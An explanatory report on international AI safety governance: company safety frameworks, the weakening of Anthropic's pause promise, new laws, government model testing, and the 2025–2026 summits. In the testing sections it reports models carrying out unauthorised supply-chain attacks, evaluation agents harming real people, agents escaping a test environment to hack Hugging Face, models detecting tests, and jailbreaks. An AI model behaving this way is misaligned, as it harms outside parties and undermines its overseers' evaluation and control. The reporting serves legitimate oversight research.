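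Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. They assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. One researcher scored each framework on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, giving more credit for firm wording such as "we will" than for "we may consider". Two others then checked the scores for consistency.

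The Index covers nine companies in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, read evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and gave letter grades in each area. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

| Company | Framework score, 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
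| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No framework | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

The low percentages do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. A company could keep every commitment and still score badly against the standards of a nuclear plant, which the nuclear industry took decades to develop. The more useful figure may be 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing provision on each criterion. That is three times the median of 18%, so much of the shortfall is in things that at least one competitor has already promised.

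Some of the criteria do overlap with the Seoul text. Clause II requires thresholds that people can check, yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without defining them. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, because the companies mostly described research they hoped to do. The frameworks did better on the process that clause IV requires. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model.

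Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company that behaves badly could still rank highly if its framework is well written. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The Future of Life Institute looked at more evidence but could not verify what companies told it, and it campaigns for stricter rules. Both reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, and I trust that ranking more than any particular score.

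*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 companies that had joined the Biden administration's earlier pledges by July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged about 41%. The Seoul record has the same split, since all six members published frameworks. Big developers have staff to write such documents and face more scrutiny if they don't publish them.

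### Disputed releases and weaker frameworks

xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities and test results. Its draft framework had committed it to sharing such results. The draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. When xAI published the final framework in August, those thresholds were gone.

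Google had a similar dispute over timing. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a model card only some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company denied it. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting a model's capabilities, so the accusation relied more on the intent of the commitments than on their wording.

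Changes to the frameworks themselves may matter more. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's draft with the August version and found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" and removed a commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards. xAI had also committed in the draft to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, but in the August version it said only that it might.

Google DeepMind made comparable changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research, while version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaced the names of three internal committees with "appropriate governance function" and let the company consider how little a model might add to the risk that competitors were already creating. Other revisions broadened the framework,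 which by April 2026 covered manipulation, misalignment and risky internal use of models.

Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly justified the weaker passages, according to Stelling and colleagues. The companies had promised in Seoul to give public reasons when their approaches changed, so this looks like a small breach.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also allows the company to relax its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' systems, provided that it publicly acknowledges doing so, judges that overall risk does not rise, and keeps its safeguards stronger than theirs. Meta's new framework of April 2026 improved on the previous one by including loss of control, but the Future of Life Institute judged that Meta, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had weakened or dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally.

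These exceptions for competitors are not in Clause IV, but they have a clear logic. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model, one company's restraint prevents little harm and loses it customers. But when every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard gives the next a reason to lower its own.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published more about its revisions than any other signatory, so its promise is the easiest to follow. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, eight months before Seoul, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. If tests showed that a model had reached a certain capability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, the company had to apply the safeguards for the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause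 dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

That promise was in force when Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments. It already met most of clause IV, although the company had left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined.

In October 2024 Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy and admitted some lapses under the old one. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out what a model could do. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

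In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. In May it applied its third-level safeguards to a model for the first time, which is the best evidence that the policy changed the company's behaviour. The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. But that same month Anthropic narrowed the third-level security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

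Anthropic kept its pause promise through all these versions, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. But the promise was no longer absolute by version 2.2, in which Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post published with the new policy:

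- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests did not prove that the risk was high either, and a slower laboratory trial had also been inconclusive.
- **Little government action.** The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together. It found that politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead.
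- **Safeguards beyond one company.** Some protections for the higher levels might be impossible to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

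Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company will keep at least its existing protections against its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts will review that report in some circumstances. It will also publish safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and grade its own progress toward them. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

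Anthropic revised the policy again in April and May. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though the policy no longer required it to. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as current.

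The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. One of the Index's reviewers wrote that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, cited the detailed explanation as proof that a company can change its framework openly.

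The explanation satisfies the Seoul promise to give reasons but not clause IV, under which a company that cannot keep risk below its threshold must not proceed. Anthropic is in effect arguing that clause IV was a mistake for any company acting alone. That may well be right, but each of the 20 signatories made the promise without making it conditional on what its competitors did.

### Where the promises became law

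Lawmakers in several places now require large developers to have frameworks. The Index compares these rules, which closely resemble the Seoul commitments.

| Seoul promise | EU code of practice | California and New York laws |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | Identify systemic risks, always including weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Describe how the company assesses catastrophic capabilities |
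| Set thresholds | Set clear, measurable thresholds with safety margins | Describe the thresholds used |
| Explain safeguards | Apply suitable safeguards throughout a model's life | Describe the safeguards applied |
| Do not proceed above the threshold | Decide on development, release and use according to whether risk is acceptable | Describe how the company reviews risks before release or extensive internal use |
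| Publish a framework | Give a framework to the EU's AI Office | Publish a framework and comply with it |

The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Providers that refuse the code still have the same duties under the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Mistral has a model covered by these duties, the AI Office should therefore receive from it the kind of framework that the public has waited for since Seoul.

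EU negotiators had settled the main content of the Act in December 2023, and governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. The Seoul commitments therefore did not cause the legal duty, but they may have influenced the code. Experts drafted it after the summit, and it follows much the same sequence of thresholds, safeguards and decisions.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to large developers of frontier models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The Seoul commitments had no such requirement, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written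 policy requiring it to notify any outside body.

California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law does not set a level of risk at which a company must stop. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic's change. Anthropic has also written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and the state would presumably judge the company mainly by that framework.

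The evidence linking the Seoul commitments to later regulation is indirect. Anthropic wrote that the principles behind company frameworks had helped to inform SB 53, New York's law and the EU code, and GovAI called the frameworks a foundation for such regulation. But Anthropic has an interest in that account, and both the frameworks and the legislative effort began before the summit. The senator behind SB 53 had introduced an earlier bill requiring safety protocols in February 2024, which the governor vetoed that September. Seoul probably gave companies practice with the frameworks, so that by 2025 lawmakers could require something a dozen companies had already done.

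New York's RAISE Act requires much the same framework as California's SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophe. It is stricter on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its final form followed California's law, so any influence from Seoul was indirect. Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. They do not have to publish a framework. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Parliament passed the law seven months after the Seoul summit, which may have influenced it, but lawmakers had been working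 on AI bills since 2020.

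## The AI safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

At the first two summits, governments began two projects that have continued since. They set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test the most advanced models and study their risks. They also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, in which Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts review the research on what AI can do and how it could cause harm. Neither the British and American institutes nor the experts can order a company to do anything, so a fair measure of both projects is whether anyone acts on their findings.

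### How Britain and the United States set up their institutes

The British government launched its AI safety institute during the Bletchley summit, building on the taskforce that Ian Hogarth had chaired since June 2023. In London on 1 November, the day the summit began, Kamala Harris announced an American institute. The Commerce Department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and has no power to regulate AI. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to develop tests together and carry out at least one joint exercise.

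The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has far more money than the American one. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority use of over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for its first year.

### How an institute tests a model

An evaluation begins with a specific danger, such as a model helping an amateur make a dangerous virus. The testers break this into tasks they can score. Some are written questions with known answers. In others, the model works as an agent, using software tools and taking many steps without human help, and the testers record how far it gets into a simulated computer network. They may also measure whether novices do better in a laboratory with the model's help than without. The testers compare the results with those of earlier models or human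 specialists and send them to the model's developer, which decides what to do.

Testers often want a version of the model without its safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will score badly on a virology test even if it could answer the questions, and someone could later bypass the refusals or steal the weights. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards under their May 2026 agreements with the American institute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

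The two institutes first tested unreleased models together in the autumn of 2024. They examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, mainly for skills in biology, hacking and software development. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. Sonnet completed 36% of the British institute's own apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks. The testers also tried well-known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) on Sonnet, and most worked. Neither set of results pointed to a catastrophic capability, and both companies released their models.

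By late 2025, leading models succeeded on about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, The Star reported. It published its findings six days after the announcement. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's hardest test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and did so in three of ten attempts.

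A low score is harder to interpret, because a model that fails on a small computing budget may succeed if testers let it run longer. An institute with little money may therefore wrongly conclude that a model is safe. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises the UK institute's advice to always read cyber results alongside the budget used for the test.

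Some tests measure misbehaviour instead of skill. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Nobody had told the model to attack, so this kind of test is more directly relevant to concerns about loss of control.

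The AI Security Institute also disclosed an accident of its own in August 2026, in which agents in a cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people, beyond their assigned task. The institute explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. It stopped its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor evaluations as they ran. It was able to resume most of those tests around the end of September.

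### Access depends on companies and on Washington

The British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding, but two years later it had not done so.

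This arrangement proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official said the request was made partly "because they're American companies", and that the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had now withheld a model from the British testers twice in a month.

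The administration reversed its request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. The episode still showed Britain that a third party could interrupt its access even when the companies were willing to grant it.

The American institute's agreements are voluntary too. Axios reported that the Commerce Department renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit President Trump's AI plan. Companies have more reason to cooperate with Washington than with London, however, because the American government has other ways to restrict them, while Britain has no comparable power over a company in California. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the American government's request, so that officials could assess the model. *New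 Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) compared this to an earlier directive that made Anthropic restrict two models because of their hacking ability.

### What the new names changed

Kyle renamed the British body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also added a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Its main subjects remained weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That July the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

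The American change was more political. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told it to assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign rules on American technology. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from China's DeepSeek reflected those priorities. CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. It also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

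The American center's name has apparently changed again. In October 2026 the British institute called its American partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

Dropping "safety" from the institutes' names did not reduce their testing. The American institute had agreements with two developers before the change and has added three since. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* presents the same kind of pre-release evaluation as a matter of national security. The change was worst for those who had wanted the institutes to pay more attention to bias and other present harms, because both bodies now concentrate even more on the misuse risks that dominated the Bletchley summit.

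### The network and its joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on the annex to the Seoul Declaration. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network has carried out three joint exercises:

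- **A pilot in November 2024.** American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests of academic knowledge, invented facts and several languages on Meta's Llama 3.1. Small differences in method changed the results.
- **A language test, published in June 2025.** Singapore led nine members in testing two open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, with over 6,000 prompts. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. Automated graders sometimes disagreed with human ones.
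- **A test of agents, in July 2025.** Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests and treated the models' scores as secondary.

These exercises addressed the problem that two governments can test the same model and get different results. Until governments solve this, a company can dispute an unwelcome result, and one government has little reason to rely on another's tests. The problem is more basic than checking a dangerous model before its release, which none of the exercises did.

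In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name accurately describes the joint exercises, so the renaming probably changed little in practice. Britain also became the network's coordinator. This was a more substantial change, because the United States had been the first chair. The members later met in Seoul and agreed a best-practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

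### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The British institute provides the secretariat for Bengio's report. The first version came out just before the Seoul summit.

| Edition | Date | Governments and bodies that nominated advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
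| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025, because a year had proved too long to wait between editions.

A team of researchers writes each edition. Advisers nominated by governments, senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society comment on drafts, and the writers decide which comments to accept. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the experts had full discretion over the content. This differs greatly from the UN's climate panel, Sunak's model, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The writers can therefore publish a finding that a government dislikes, but governments have not agreed to the wording and can ignore it.

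A government backs an edition of the report by nominating an adviser, which does not mean it endorses every finding. China and the United States both backed the 2024 and 2025 editions. Bengio confirmed that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, while China still backed it. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) mentions more than 30 countries and organisations but does not mention that the United States, home to most of the leading developers, had left.

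### What the experts found, and where they disagreed

The findings on biological weapons changed most. The 2024 edition found no clear current threat from general-purpose models. The January 2025 edition cited a test in which evaluators preferred o1's plans for producing biological threats to plans by experts with doctorates 72% of the time. The 2026 edition reported that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, applied its third-level safeguards in May 2025. None of this proves that a novice could build a weapon, since a good written plan is only one part of the work.

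The 2026 International AI Safety Report cited a hacking competition in which an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams. It also found that criminals and state-backed groups were already using general-purpose AI in their hacking operations.

Loss of control divided the experts most. According to the 2025 edition, some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but wanted action because the harm would be so severe. They broadly agreed that models at the time were not capable enough to cause it. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues described early signs of the relevant behaviour, but not at a level that would let a system escape control. They also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, an evaluation before release could miss its dangerous behaviour.

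The experts also disagreed about how fast AI would improve, which affects almost every other estimate. The International AI Safety Report described a wider "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless rules if they act early but may act too late if they wait for proof.

Five months after the 2026 edition came out, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. People regained control, so the incident does not contradict the February assessment, but it shows how quickly an annual review can go out of date.

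### Who has acted on the tests and the report

The best evidence that the tests matter comes from the companies' accounts, which, though self-reported, describe specific repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer for the user. Combined with another known weakness, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also credited the British institute with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said that one universal jailbreak found by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards.

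No company is known to have cancelled a release because of an institute's finding. The American government has restricted releases, including that of GPT-5.6, but the White House keeps its framework for evaluating models secret (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much any test result influenced those decisions.

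The clearest link between an institute and a government decision dates from 30 November 2026, when the British institute published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof that these methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

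Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI the same day and said he would chair it. He said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He also called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) links his warning to talks with the institute and with the heads of AI companies, so the institute was one influence among several.

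There is less evidence that the International AI Safety Report has been used, and most of it is indirect. Bengio and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the first two editions, also led the group that drafted the technical safeguards in the EU's code of practice. The experts whom California's governor asked for advice on frontier AI cited the 2025 edition, and the senator behind SB 53 revised the bill to follow their recommendations. Lawmakers did not name a finding of the report as the reason for a rule in either case, and no company appears to have publicly changed a release decision because of it. The report's method has had some influence, since the UN has created its own scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

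### The objection that neither can compel anyone

After the Hugging Face attack, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), also raised the issue of the companies' closeness to government. Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak before Bletchley and dismissed the charge of regulatory capture, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research agency. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

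The AI Security Institute answered the general objection in October 2026, without naming its critics. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The institute wants to work out good practice with them, which could later become formal technical standards. That is a reasonable position for a research body, because only Parliament could give it legal powers. It is also a slow way to deal with a company that refuses to cooperate, since a technical standard binds nobody until a law or contract requires it.

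Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to support British firms that test AI and to do more research on verification, or ways to check what a developer is really doing. This would keep the institute useful even if a company denied it access, but the government still would not learn what an unreleased model could do.

The report's experts face a similar complaint. Britain deliberately ruled out policy recommendations from the start, and Inside Privacy notes that the 2026 edition still makes no specific recommendations. This limit has probably helped keep China and the EU on the same panel, because a government can support a review of evidence without accepting anyone's policy.

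The European Commission, a founding member of the network, has legal power under the AI Act. Its AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models and require access to them, and a provider that refuses risks a fine.

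## The Paris and New Delhi summits of 2025 and 2026

France hosted the third AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi a year later. Both summits focused on investment and development, whereas Bletchley had focused on safety. The number of governments and organisations endorsing the main declaration rose from 29 in 2023 to 92 in 2026, while its passages on danger shrank to almost nothing. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration but endorsed the New Delhi one, which does not contain the word "safety".

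### How France changed the agenda

President Emmanuel Macron's government named its meeting the AI Action Summit. "Action" mostly meant getting people and businesses to adopt AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and to promote France, which has Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, and plenty of nuclear electricity for data centres. He told the summit that France could just "plug, baby, plug", a reference to Trump's promise to "drill, baby, drill".

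The organisers divided the work into five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. They also invited far more people than Britain had, and more than 1,000 came to Paris from over 100 countries, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. CSIS noted that the larger attendance made agreement harder, but it suited a host looking for investors. Macron announced €109 billion in investment commitments for France. Von der Leyen announced €200 billion for Europe. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the European Commission would add the rest.

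Safety became a marginal topic at the summit. Some of the roughly 100 side events dealt with loss of control, and Bengio, whose first full report had come out less than two weeks earlier, spoke at many of them. China announced its own counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due that week, but none of the companies presented one at the summit, where they showed new products instead.

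### What the Paris statement contains

The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet is about two pages long. In it, the signatories set six priorities. Five were to widen access to AI, help innovation while avoiding market concentration, use AI in ways that are good for jobs, make it environmentally sustainable, and cooperate on governing it. Safety was one of seven qualities listed in the remaining priority, which was to make AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy.

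The practical steps were modest. Some participants launched a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an International Energy Agency observatory on AI's energy use and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They also reaffirmed earlier plans for a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance.

The passage on safety comes near the end. The signatories wrote that AI's benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only thing they called a risk was AI's effect on "information integrity", which broadly means disinformation. They did not mention weapons or loss of control, both of which ministers in Seoul had described nine months earlier.

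China and India were among the signatories. Published counts vary, probably because governments joined over several days. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, counted 57 states and bodies. Climate Action later counted 63, made up of 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

### Why the United States refused

The Law Gazette reported that the American government declined to give its reasons. According to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Worldcrunch also pointed to the wording "sustainable and inclusive". Safety is unlikely to have been the obstacle, since the statement contained so little about it.

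Vice President JD Vance explained the administration's thinking more fully in a speech on 11 February. Reuters quoted him as saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and he said he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists four priorities: keeping American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and ensuring that workers benefit.

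In the speech's best-known line, Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, an argument some critics of frontier regulation had already made in 2023.

Much of the speech was about Europe and China. Vance criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection as burdens on American firms. In a passage quoted by DW, he warned that countries that bought cheap technology from authoritarian governments were chaining themselves to a master that wanted to seize their information infrastructure. He left before von der Leyen spoke. Macron replied in the closing address that he also wanted to cut red tape, but that AI needed some regulation for people to trust it.

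### Why Britain refused

LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reported Downing Street's explanation that Britain had not signed because the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security. Not everybody believed this explanation, and Downing Street denied that it was following the United States.

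Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also reported that Britain had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

The government repeated its explanation almost word for word that July, in a letter from Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the statement and still intended to legislate on AI.

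Some evidence supports Britain's official explanation for not signing the Paris statement. The statement left out national security, and the government renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute three days after the summit. But signing would not have stopped Britain from working on security elsewhere, and the timing made it hard to test Britain's denial that Washington had influenced the decision. Britain's decision in New Delhi a year later makes the explanation look even weaker.

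### The complaints about Paris

Safety campaigners were angry about the statement before anyone signed it. The Future of Life Institute called the text vague and unambitious and urged countries not to sign. CSIS reported that many civil society groups that had welcomed Bletchley were also disappointed, because frontier models had become much more capable since then.

Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a statement published by Anthropic, he predicted that AI systems would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to concentrate on three subjects:

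- how democracies could keep their lead in AI, including control over the supply of chips
- the security risks, from biological weapons to systems that act on their own
- the disruption of labour markets

On security, Amodei asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous capabilities, with outside evaluators taking part. California later put something similar into law. His first subject, how democracies could stay ahead of China, was less realistic for this kind of summit because China was unlikely to sign a declaration about it.

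Other critics thought the Paris summit had failed to meet its own goals. Leslie, a researcher quoted by Euronews (2025), said it had not gone far enough on "ecosystem level inequities". Leslie wanted more discussion of fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, and of access to computing power.

Tasioulas and his co-authors, who work at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, also thought the summit had missed an opportunity, but they welcomed the move away from the earlier focus on AI safety. Müller and Spielkamp, who lead AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, saw one lasting gain. They wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that the debate about AI's own sustainability had reached international politics and was "there to stay".

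### What India wanted

India's AI Impact Summit lasted five days and was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The organisers built it around three "sutras", or guiding principles: people, planet and progress. Under these they placed seven "chakras", or areas of work.

The declaration has a section for each area. In most sections, the governments agree that something is important and then take note of a voluntary project.

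| Area | Project attached to it |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on access to the basic resources for building AI |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful uses for other countries to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
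| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient systems and a guide to infrastructure |

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) publishes the full text. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, at least once in each of the seven areas. The governments promise no money and set no deadlines.

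### How the declaration treats danger

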